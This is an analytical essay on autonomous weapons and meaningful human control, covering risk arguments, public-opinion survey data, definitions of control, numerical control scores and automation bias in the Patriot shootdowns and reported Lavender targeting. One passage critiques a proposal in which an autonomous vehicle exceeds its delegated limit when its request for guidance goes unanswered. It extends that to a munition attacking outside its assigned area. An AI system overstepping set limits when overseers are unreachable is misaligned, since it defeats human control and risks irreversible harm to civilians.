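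Of three possible safety policies, one halves everyone's risk. A second saves more lives but makes a million people five times less safe for the sake of the rest. A third makes everyone safer by different amounts, so it harms nobody. Simpson and Müller argue that replacing soldiers with robots, which removes the risk to those soldiers, is like the third policy as long as the robots endanger enemy civilians less than human soldiers would. They therefore require that the robots pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows.

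This is a better test than asking whether a machine can be perfect, but nobody can apply it without evidence from realistic conditions. Simpson and Müller leave open whether robots would pass, noting that Arkin expects they would and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects they would not. The test also compares only the risks within a war. If armies that no longer feared casualties went to war more often, civilians could face more danger even if each attack were safer.

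### What does "99% accurate" mean?

Claims about accuracy can mislead even when they are true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon's software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets, and that it classifies 99% of each group correctly. It flags 99 of the lawful targets. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 objects, which is another 99, so half of its alarms are wrong.

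The software makes few mistakes, but it checks 99 times as many objects that are not lawful targets as objects that are. If half of the 10,000 objects were lawful targets, the same software would raise 4,950 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only 1% of its alarms would be wrong. To match that rate when just 100 are lawful targets, it could mistake only one of the other 9,900 for a target.

The danger therefore depends on where a military uses the weapon. A ship's gun at sea has few chances to mistake a harmless object for a missile, because few harmless objects approach that fast. A weapon searching a city for a handful of fighters encounters many civilians it could mistake for them, and the fighters may look like everyone else.

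A false alarm in this example might be a boulder or a burnt-out truck, so the example does not show that half the weapon's strikes would kill civilians. It also does not show that people would do better, since a soldier with the same error rates would raise the same number of false alarms. A second check that was also right 99% of the time would reduce the 99 false alarms to about one and keep 98 of the correct ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the weapon's. Fog or a good decoy could cause errors in both. Even a correct alarm only identifies the object, and attacking it could still do excessive harm to civilians nearby.

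### Would restraint make anyone safer?

The security argument is that keeping people in charge of attacks lowers the risk of accidental or reckless war when many states and armed groups have autonomous weapons. On this view, the weapons can react faster than people can think, which leaves less time to correct a mistake. One person can also launch many of them, because they do not need an operator each, and this makes force easier to use.

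Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats. One boat mistakes a fishing vessel's sudden turn for an attack and fires. The other side's boats return fire, and both fleets are fighting before any officer has learned about the fishing vessel. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) finds similar concerns in earlier research, including faster decisions in a crisis, a lower threshold for using force and an arms race. The ICRC adds that armed groups could acquire or modify weapons that target people, and that criminals or terrorists could use them.

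One objection is that restraint gives rivals an advantage. Sparrow gives two reasons for this, although he opposes these weapons. In air combat especially, the time available for a decision may become too short for a human, and an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator. A weapon that has to wait for approval is then likely to lose to one that does not, so once one country can do without human oversight, every country has a strong incentive to follow.

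Simpson and Müller answer that countries have given up useful weapons before, as when members of the 1997 Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines. They argue that giving up a future advantage is easier than giving up one that armies already rely on. In a statement before the Geneva conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots also urged states to act before autonomous weapons become "entrenched in military practice". The groups said that reports of testing and deployment were already growing.

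The mine ban is only a partial precedent, because the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Inspectors can also recognise a mine by looking at it, whereas the Super aEgis II sentry gun looks the same whether or not its software waits for a person's approval to fire. A state that gave up autonomous weapons while its rivals kept them would therefore run a military risk. An agreement that also bound its rivals would reduce this risk, but only as far as each side could check that the others were complying.

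### Which objections could better technology remove?

Better sensors and software could remove the objection that weapons misidentify their targets. Objections based on today's unreliability, such as the AI company Anthropic's, would no longer apply if tests in realistic conditions showed that the weapons had become reliable enough. Recognising surrender is a harder version of the same problem, but progress is possible there too.

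It is less clear whether technology could solve the problem of proportionality. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can write moral reasoning down as a set of rules, and that machines cannot act for the right reasons even if they do the right thing. The article rejects both claims, along with Sparrow's responsibility gap, and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. A system that learns from examples does not need a complete set of written rules, but people would still have to agree which past attacks were proportionate before it could learn from them.

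The dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Sparrow's argument becomes stronger as machines become more independent, though a law that named the person responsible could answer much of it. Technical progress may also worsen the security problem by producing faster and cheaper weapons. Reducing that danger would take agreements between rivals and limits on where and how long such weapons may operate.

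### The Martens clause

Many of these disputes concern weapons that no treaty mentions by name. The Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference, was written for such cases. It provides that where treaties have no specific rule, people in war remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Governments have repeated it in later treaties, including the preamble to the CCW.

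Opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to the Martens Clause because a weapon might offend public conscience even if no treaty bans it. Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On a cautious reading, it only prevents a state from arguing that anything no treaty forbids is lawful. On a bolder reading, humanity and public conscience can themselves make a weapon unlawful. That reading still requires evidence of what the public conscience is. Opinion surveys are one source, although a quick answer to a questionnaire may not be a considered moral judgement.

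### What people in nine countries think

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. The polling company Ipsos recruited them from online panels and set quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three uses, such as recommending evacuation routes, did not directly involve killing. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

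The table shows average ratings for three of these uses. The last column shows average agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Analysing satellite images | Suggesting attacks | Destroying enemy units without a human | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
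| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. This seems inconsistent with the strong agreement that machines should never decide alone. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the question described a defensive system and "enemy units", which may have sounded less troubling than a machine hunting people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

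General attitudes to AI predicted support best. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much people thought AI would benefit society, their average support for the six uses was 0.45 points higher, other things being equal. For each extra point of willingness to use military force, it was 0.17 points higher. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to average support for the six uses, but in an unplanned follow-up analysis it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country needed to keep up with its rivals, though the survey cannot test that explanation.

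These results give some support to an appeal to public conscience against weapons that kill without human control, but little to a similar appeal against military AI in general. The averages may also overstate support for the six uses, because they leave out respondents who said they could not assess any of them. These people made up 28.5% of respondents in France and 6.6% in China, and across the sample they tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle. The survey also did not cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel or South Korea, where people live closer to these weapons or to the wars and borders where armies want to use them.

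## What makes human control meaningful?

Campaigners and scholars who agree that a person should control an attack have different views on what that person must know, how close to the attack they must decide, and whether they must be able to stop the weapon after deciding. They mostly discuss these questions using the term "meaningful human control".

### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Some later authors are less clear about its origin. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) first attributes the concept to two philosophers who wrote about it in 2018, and mentions Article 36's earlier paper only later in the same chapter.

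The group took its name from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether new weapons would be lawful. An "Article 36 review" is a government's legal check on a weapon, not an assessment by the campaigners. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the group has also written about such reviews, in a paper listed in its *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016).

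The phrase began as a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But guidance from his own ministry, dating from 2011, described letting a drone fire on the evidence of its own sensors as "only a small technical step". The guidance treated this as lawful if the system assessed the legal principles properly. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the campaigners replied that a person sets some limits for every weapon, even a fully autonomous one, so a bare promise of human control rules out very little. They asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

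- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular object, the aim of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there.
- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Two years later Article 36 (2015) added that control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Article 36 (2016) then reduced the case to two premises. The first is that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not have control in any real sense. These premises rule out unsupervised machines and uninformed operators, but they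 do not establish how much control is enough in the cases between.

### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, compared what advocates had written about the phrase with how armed forces use existing weapons. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
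2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

Meaningful control requires a conscious decision, enough knowledge of the situation, and a weapon tested in the conditions where it is used. A sentry who fires at a shape in the dark makes a conscious decision but knows too little. Even a gunner who knows everything about the target lacks control if the gun behaves differently in heavy rain and nobody has tested it in those conditions.

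Horowitz and Scharre think a person can have meaningful control over a weapon without much time to decide or direct sight of the target. They give the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and computers guide the missile after launch. A definition that excluded this case would also exclude much of present-day air combat, and they think any usable definition has to take account of how people already use weapons.

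Horowitz and Scharre also describe a dispute about what the phrase "meaningful human control" adds to the law. Some people see it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that commanders can obey the existing rules. Others, whom they call maximalists, want a separate requirement that would make a weapon without meaningful human control illegal even if it could satisfy every existing rule. Horowitz and Scharre list worries that might justify this, including the responsibility gap and the danger that a faulty weapon would attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it. But they describe compliance with international law as the basic purpose.

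CNAS (2015), the American think tank where both men held posts, told governments in April that the three components helped explain how people control weapons that are not autonomous. It declined to say whether the concept of meaningful human control was useful or necessary, or whether members of the CCW should adopt it. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the components as the two men's proposal for a treaty.

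### Before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote a fuller account, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, for diplomats at the UN talks. Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36, so the paper develops the group's own idea and is not an independent assessment of it.

People control any machine better if it is predictable, reliable and transparent. A transparent machine lets its users find out why it did something, and a reliable one should also limit harm when it fails. For example, a munition that loses contact might drop into the sea without exploding. The user also needs accurate information about the outcome they want, the machine and the place where it will operate. Someone must act while that information is still current and be able to intervene in time, and identifiable people must answer for the result.

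Roff and Moyes then assign these elements to three stages. Before a war, designers, buyers and trainers decide how the weapon will behave and where soldiers may use it. During an attack, a commander weighs what the weapon is likely to do in that place against the risk of unwanted harm. Afterwards, investigators and courts establish who was responsible, and the prospect of being held responsible affects how carefully everyone acts in the earlier stages.

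Their most demanding claim is about the middle stage. A general who approves a campaign does not control each attack within it, so control has to exist at the tactical level, where someone judges whether a specific attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon therefore may not go from one attack to the next unless a person makes a new legal judgement and orders it to.

The law of war addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the advocacy group Article 36 insists that this means people. Software that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process that a commander should already have judged lawful; it does not apply the law itself. If armies could call a week of strikes across a whole province one attack, a commander could approve them all on a broad forecast, even if some of the strikes would be unlawful when judged alone. Roff and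 Moyes want human control partly to stop armies from defining "attack" this broadly.

One attack may lawfully hit several objects, but nobody has defined where an attack ends. The group Article 36 imagines a weapon striking each of several fighting vehicles. Treating this as one attack seems reasonable if the vehicles are in a limited area that the commander knows about. As they spread out, the commander knows less about what surrounds each one, and at some point a single legal judgement can no longer cover them all. Article 36 admits that neither the law nor its own list of elements fixes that point.

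In equally complex surroundings, a commander always has less control over a weapon that searches a larger area or searches for longer, because people come and go and the commander's own aims may change. But surroundings differ in complexity, so a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small patch of land.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, observe that a person can take part in an operation without controlling it. The person may influence only the less important steps, lack the information or presence of mind to respond well, or misunderstand what the machine can do. Blaming them would then be unfair, and a prosecution might also fail, since criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to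 act differently.

Their account builds on the work of John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers of free will. As Liu and Xu summarise the theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A driver on an empty road who would brake if a child ran out is in control, even if no child appears. A driver having a seizure is not, even if the car happens to stay in its lane.

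Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two necessary conditions for machines. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander wants to destroy tanks and spare ambulances, a munition tracks those reasons if it would dive at a tank but turn away from an ambulance. A munition that hits a tank only because no ambulance drove past does not track them, even though the result is the same. They mention a fatal crash in 2016, in which a car driving itself mistook a white lorry for the sky. The driver had good reason to want the car to stop, but the car did not respond to the lorry in its path.

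*Tracing* means that one can follow the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

This account is unusual because tracking does not require anyone to steer or watch the machine while it operates. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking increases as the machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons more closely. An awkward consequence is that a very capable autonomous weapon might track reasons better than a tired soldier. Someone also has to decide whose moral reasons are relevant and which ones, a point made in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software. The doctor, the patient and the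 manager may disagree in a hospital, and the commander and the civilians under the flight path can certainly disagree in war.

### Limits on the weapon, the place and the supervision

In a joint report in 2020, SIPRI and the ICRC took a more practical approach and asked what armed forces could restrict. They grouped the answers under the weapon's parameters, the environment where it operates and human supervision. For a loitering munition, the parameters would include the kind of target, the size of the search area and the flying time. A limit on the environment might keep it away from places where civilians live. Supervision would mean that someone can watch it and call it back.

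Officers can write limits like these into an order, which they could hardly do with "respond to the relevant moral reasons". But someone still has to judge whether the limits are strict enough for each attack.

### One munition in three settings

The accounts are easier to compare on a single example. Suppose a country owns a loitering munition and uses it in three invented settings.

- At sea, it hunts for one type of radar over 4 square kilometres of open water for 20 minutes. Intelligence staff have verified that only enemy warships carry this radar. An operator can recall the munition by radio.
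- Near a city, it hunts for "military vehicles" over 400 square kilometres for six hours, with no radio link.
- In the third setting, the munition sends an operator the label "military vehicle" each time it finds something. The operator sees nothing else and has a few seconds to approve the strike.

The city search covers 100 times the area of the sea search and lasts 18 times as long. The duration matters because targets and bystanders can move. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the naval commander needs to know about traffic well outside the search area. Patrols could probably check that much water. But a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could cover 300 kilometres in six hours, and no commander can know about every vehicle within that distance of a city.

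The target profiles also differ. A verified radar signal identifies a kind of warship, whereas the profile "military vehicles" could include an army ambulance, which the law protects, or an old army lorry that a farmer bought.

None of the authors discussed this example, so the table applies their criteria to it.

| What the account looks for | At sea | Near the city | From a label |
|---|---|---|---|
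| Informed decision, enough information, tested weapon | Yes, if testing and training were good | No: the commander knows too little about what it may hit | No: the operator decides without enough information |
| Human judgement over each attack, with a chance to intervene | Yes | No: the forecast is poor and nobody can intervene | No: the operator acts in time but without understanding |
| Tracking | Mostly, because the operator can recall it if the facts change | No: it would ignore most changes that matter | Depends on the software, since the operator adds almost nothing |
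| Tracing | Yes, if an officer understands the weapon and their own responsibility | Possibly, if the commander knew the danger and launched anyway | Not to the operator; perhaps to a commander or designer |
| Limits on parameters, environment and supervision | All three are present | All three are weak or missing | Supervision is nominal, so the other limits have to do the work |

The city search lacks meaningful human control on every account, but for different reasons, and tracing shows the difference best. A commander who understood how dangerous the munition was and launched it anyway would be easy to blame, so there might be no responsibility gap. The attack would still lack meaningful human control because the weapon could not respond to an ambulance, so having someone to punish is a poor substitute for control.

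The operator who sees only a two-word label has as little time as Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot, but much less information. The pilot has training, several sensors and some idea of who is in the sky. Giving the operator a minute instead of a few seconds would not help much unless they could use it to look at more than the label. Experiments are needed to find out whether real operators use such time well.

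Even the sea search would not satisfy everyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that some lawyers and philosophers, including Peter Asaro, require a person to make a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. In the sea search, the munition may find a ship up to 20 minutes after a person decides to launch it. Anyone who considers that delay too long would have to explain why a slow cruise missile is acceptable, since its crew also decides well before impact. One possible answer is that the missile's crew chose the particular target.

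### Is the phrase too vague?

The most common complaint is that "meaningful" has no agreed definition. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without one, the phrase could become "an empty platitude" that appears to settle the problem and leads to bad policy. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even supporters have not agreed on its content. The same problem appears in medicine, where the literature review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential, though many authors named tracing and tracking. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) reports that lawyers also still contest the concept.

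Article 36 replies that the vagueness is deliberate. It argues that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until governments specified what the term required, so debating the adjective only delays that work. The group prefers "meaningful" because it is general and suggests human meaning, whereas "appropriate" points to the particular context.

This is a fair defence of using the phrase as a heading for negotiations, since negotiators can define it later, but a weaker defence of using it in a finished promise such as KAIST's. The law of war also contains open-ended words, such as "excessive" in the rule on proportionality, but armies have had decades to work out what those words mean in practice.

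Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. These three settings suggest that people could agree on a good deal without a complete definition of meaningful human control. Area and flying time are measurable, so a rule could cap both even while philosophers argued about tracking. The cap would still be partly arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to accept 20 minutes but not 25.

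### How much of the control can happen in planning?

Another criticism is that the debate focuses on the final decision to fire, while armed forces exercise most of their control earlier. Planners choose a target, study it, estimate the harm to civilians and pick a weapon, often before the crew that fires it has heard of the mission. The lawyer Merel Ekelhof made this argument in 2019, and Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, summarise her as showing that control is distributed across the whole targeting process. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Roorda goes further and claims that following NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough to preserve meaningful human control.

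Part of this criticism does not apply to Roff and Moyes, who include design, purchasing and training in their account and accept that different people may act at different points. They insist only that earlier decisions cannot replace a judgement about the attack itself. The two sides would hardly disagree about the sea setting, where the operator with the recall link may have nothing to do and nearly all the control lies in the planning: the verified signal, the small area and the short flight.

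Plans become less reliable as the information behind them ages. If staff checked the roads outside the city at noon and the munition strikes at six, their information about traffic is six hours old. Under good procedures, planners would notice this and shorten or forbid the flight, so a defender of NATO's procedures could say that the city search would never get approval. That may well be right, but then the protection comes from the limits that planners impose, and critics of autonomous weapons want to know what those limits are.

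Under the planning argument, some approvals based on a label may also count as meaningful human control. If analysts had already spent a week confirming that every vehicle in a fenced depot was military, the operator's click would be a formality after proper human judgement. In the invented example, nobody had made such checks.

### "Meaningful human command"

Some military researchers want to drop the word "control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) credits S. Kate Devitt with introducing the term "meaningful human command" in 2023. She proposed that commanders specify in advance what a system may do in a range of scenarios, much as patients write down which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves.

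Hepworth and colleagues instead base meaningful human control on mission command, in which an officer explains a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Many Western armies say they work this way. The researchers want officers to treat capable machines similarly. Supervising each step has familiar problems, such as jammed radio links and lost speed. They also point out that armies already assign responsibility through command, so a commander can answer for a machine's mission without that supervision.

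Their worked example is an unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes:

- a fast one across open ground
- a slower one partly under trees
- a steep, well-hidden one

The commander chooses the wooded route, ranks concealment above speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle later slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3% to the journey time and is within its authority. Then it meets a fallen tree. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message arrives.

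This seems sensible for an ambulance, since waiting by the fallen tree might have killed the soldier and the detour put few other people at risk. But suppose the munition near the city had the same freedom. It could detect a column of vehicles just outside the 400 square kilometres it was ordered to stay within, fail to reach the commander, and attack because that seemed to serve the commander's purpose. No later approval could undo the strike. Supporters of human control fear exactly this kind of machine, one that exceeds its limit when nobody answers, yet Hepworth and colleagues present the ambulance story as a success for disciplined initiative. The comparison is fair because they say their approach extends to autonomous weapons. They could reply that a commander should give a weapon stricter limits than an ambulance, including an absolute ban on leaving its area. That would make their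 proposal safer, but also much more like the limits on area, target and time that others already call control.

The dispute is partly about how to define meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight of a system, with the ability to intervene. Roff and Moyes ask for more in some ways and less in others. If the munition at sea had no recall link, it would fail the first definition. It might still pass under Roff and Moyes's approach, because Article 36 says only that intervention "may be necessary" for systems that operate for longer periods, and the munition operates for only 20 minutes over a small area of sea.

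Roff and Moyes want the commander to be able to predict what the weapon will do, but Hepworth and colleagues think this may not always be possible with AI. They aim instead to shape the weapon's decisions through constraints and preferences. They also accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines. Unlike a lieutenant, a munition does not fear punishment for misreading an order, and it lacks the years of shared training that make a brief order safe to give.

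### Can anyone put a number on control?

Nayak and colleagues try to settle such arguments with a numerical score designed for autonomous cyber weapons, which are programs that choose and attack computer systems on a state's behalf. An assessor rates the weapon from 0 to 1 on five criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results.

The table also applies the method to the two munitions that operate without a person approving each target. The marks are invented, and the method was designed for cyber weapons rather than physical ones.

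| Point | What earns a high mark | Weight | At sea | Near the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Thorough study of its behaviour before use | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Predict | The user can list the possible targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Override | Someone can stop it at any moment | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Time | A long gap before an action becomes irreversible | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Audit | A surviving record that outsiders can review | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
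| Total | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.175 |

The pass mark depends on the target. It equals 0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*R*), where *p* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and *R* is the required ratio of military advantage to expected harm. Nayak and colleagues set *R* at 15, which gives a pass mark of 0.875 when *p* is 0.85 and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. If *p* is 0.05 at sea and 0.5 near the city, the pass marks are about 0.32 and 0.63. The sea munition passes easily and the city munition fails, which matches the verbal accounts.

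The total can still hide a serious weakness, because high marks elsewhere make up for a low one. In an example from Nayak and colleagues, a weapon with perfect marks on four points and only 0.60 for override scores 0.88, just above the pass mark of 0.875, even though people could not reliably stop it. They therefore also require a minimum mark on each point, which for override is 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93.

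The sea munition fails that check because an enemy can jam its radio, and the marking guide gives only 0.5 for a stop command that depends on a channel which may be unavailable. The minimum for override is 0.93 whatever the target is, so the formula requires the same ability to stop a weapon over empty sea as beside a hospital. That rule may be right, but its strictness is hard to see from the formula, and it comes from a ratio of 15 that no court has adopted.

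Nayak and colleagues call the weights and other settings "illustrative" and say they did not fit them to data. They scored eleven real cyber operations between 0.19 and 0.66, all well below the pass mark for a *p* of 0.85. They then invented a well-governed defensive system, which scored 0.91 and passed. To check these results, they had a large language model score all twelve cases in three separate runs. The three sets of scores were close to one another and put all eleven real operations even further below the pass mark. But the invented system scored only 0.80 to 0.82, so it failed too. The method may be good for identifying weapons that are far from adequate control, but these results do not show that it can identify adequate control. Three runs of a language model are also a weak substitute for the panel of human experts that Nayak and colleagues recommend.

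The five questions are useful even without the arithmetic, because an assessor who has to mark "override" separately cannot hide a missing stop command behind a general claim about control. But an operator who approves strikes based on a label would never receive a score. Nayak and colleagues exclude any system in which a person authorises each action against each target, because they do not consider it autonomous. This leaves out uninformed operators who just press a button, and concern about them was half the reason for adding the word "meaningful".

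## Does a person who approves a strike control it?

An officer can approve every strike and still have very little control over what the weapons hit. Approval protects people only if the officer can notice a mistake and is willing to refuse. Armed forces have used highly automated air defences for decades, and there are public records of people failing to notice or reject those systems' mistakes. Much less is known about the AI targeting software used in recent wars, because the armies that use it publish little about how their officers check its output.

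### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose software flags a white van as carrying a rocket launcher, and an officer must decide whether to approve a strike. The officer has 20 seconds, which is long enough to confirm that the picture shows a van but not to find out who is driving it. The officer can't see the original video, so can't check the software's conclusion against it. If the software was right about the last 99 vehicles, the officer will probably expect it to be right again. And if a commander wants 50 targets by evening, every doubtful case the officer sends back puts the team behind.

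These conditions make each other worse. Pressure to keep up leaves less time for each decision, and an officer with less time has to take more on trust. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes the result as a human who is present but not "genuinely overseeing anything".

Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as relying too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error:

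- An error of commission is acting on a wrong alert. The officer approves the strike, and the van turns out to have been carrying drainpipes.
- An error of omission is missing what the machine missed. The officer overlooks an ambulance behind the van because the software did not mark it.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because a machine gave it, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

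More accurate software does not necessarily reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Accurate software may still cause less harm overall because it makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers have less reason to look for the ones that remain.

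### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose computers classify the objects its radar detects. An operator must authorise it to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, dates the first shootdown to 23 March, when a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed a battery to fire at such missiles in self-defence. Allied aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by sending a coded signal. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the British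 ultimately blamed a fault in the Tornado's equipment, whereas an unofficial account blamed the Patriot's classification. Both may be right, since a working signal might have corrected the classification.

Commanders then added a human step. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, meaning only to prepare. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below were in automatic mode, so bringing the launchers to ready caused them to fire. The interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, used its own seeker to find a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot.

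So the attack followed a human decision, a step commanders had added to prevent another accident. This safeguard failed because the officer did not understand what the order would do. An army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, had warned about its automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had some stake in being proved right. But his account agrees with the official findings. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), he reported that tests before the war had shown the system misclassifying objects, but the operators' training never covered this. The Patriot units' culture instead emphasised "trusting the system without question". The Defense Science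 Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, also found that the army had taught operators to trust the software.

The board also found causes unrelated to the operators' trust. The identification equipment performed very poorly, and batteries often had little information from other radars. In many cases there was too little data to establish exactly what had failed, so nobody can say how much automation bias contributed to the shootdowns, though it did contribute.

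American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 20,000 for each shootdown. The error rate was high per engagement but low per sortie because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Software with 99% accuracy can likewise raise as many false alarms as correct ones when real targets are rare.

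The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training had not become substantially longer, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Is this a wider problem in air defence?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied four systems involved in disasters: the Patriot and those that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in Iran in 2020. They concluded that automation had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator watches a screen where almost nothing happens, then has only moments to judge a situation that the computer has misread.

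They set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and what its known weaknesses are, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's decision. The officer who readied the Patriot launchers did not meet the first condition, and the crews and their commanders lacked much of the information needed for the second.

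Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, so their study can't show how often operators catch a mistake in time. A successful intervention prevents the disaster and may never reach the public record. Their study is better evidence that operators are an unreliable safeguard than that they are useless.

### What is known about Lavender?

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel had used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza as targets for bombing. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that those approving strikes often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify each target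 independently.

*Signals in the Noise* treats the 20-second approvals as documented, but its sources are Abraham's article and Human Rights Watch, so it adds no new testimony. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a footnote and don't set out the evidence.

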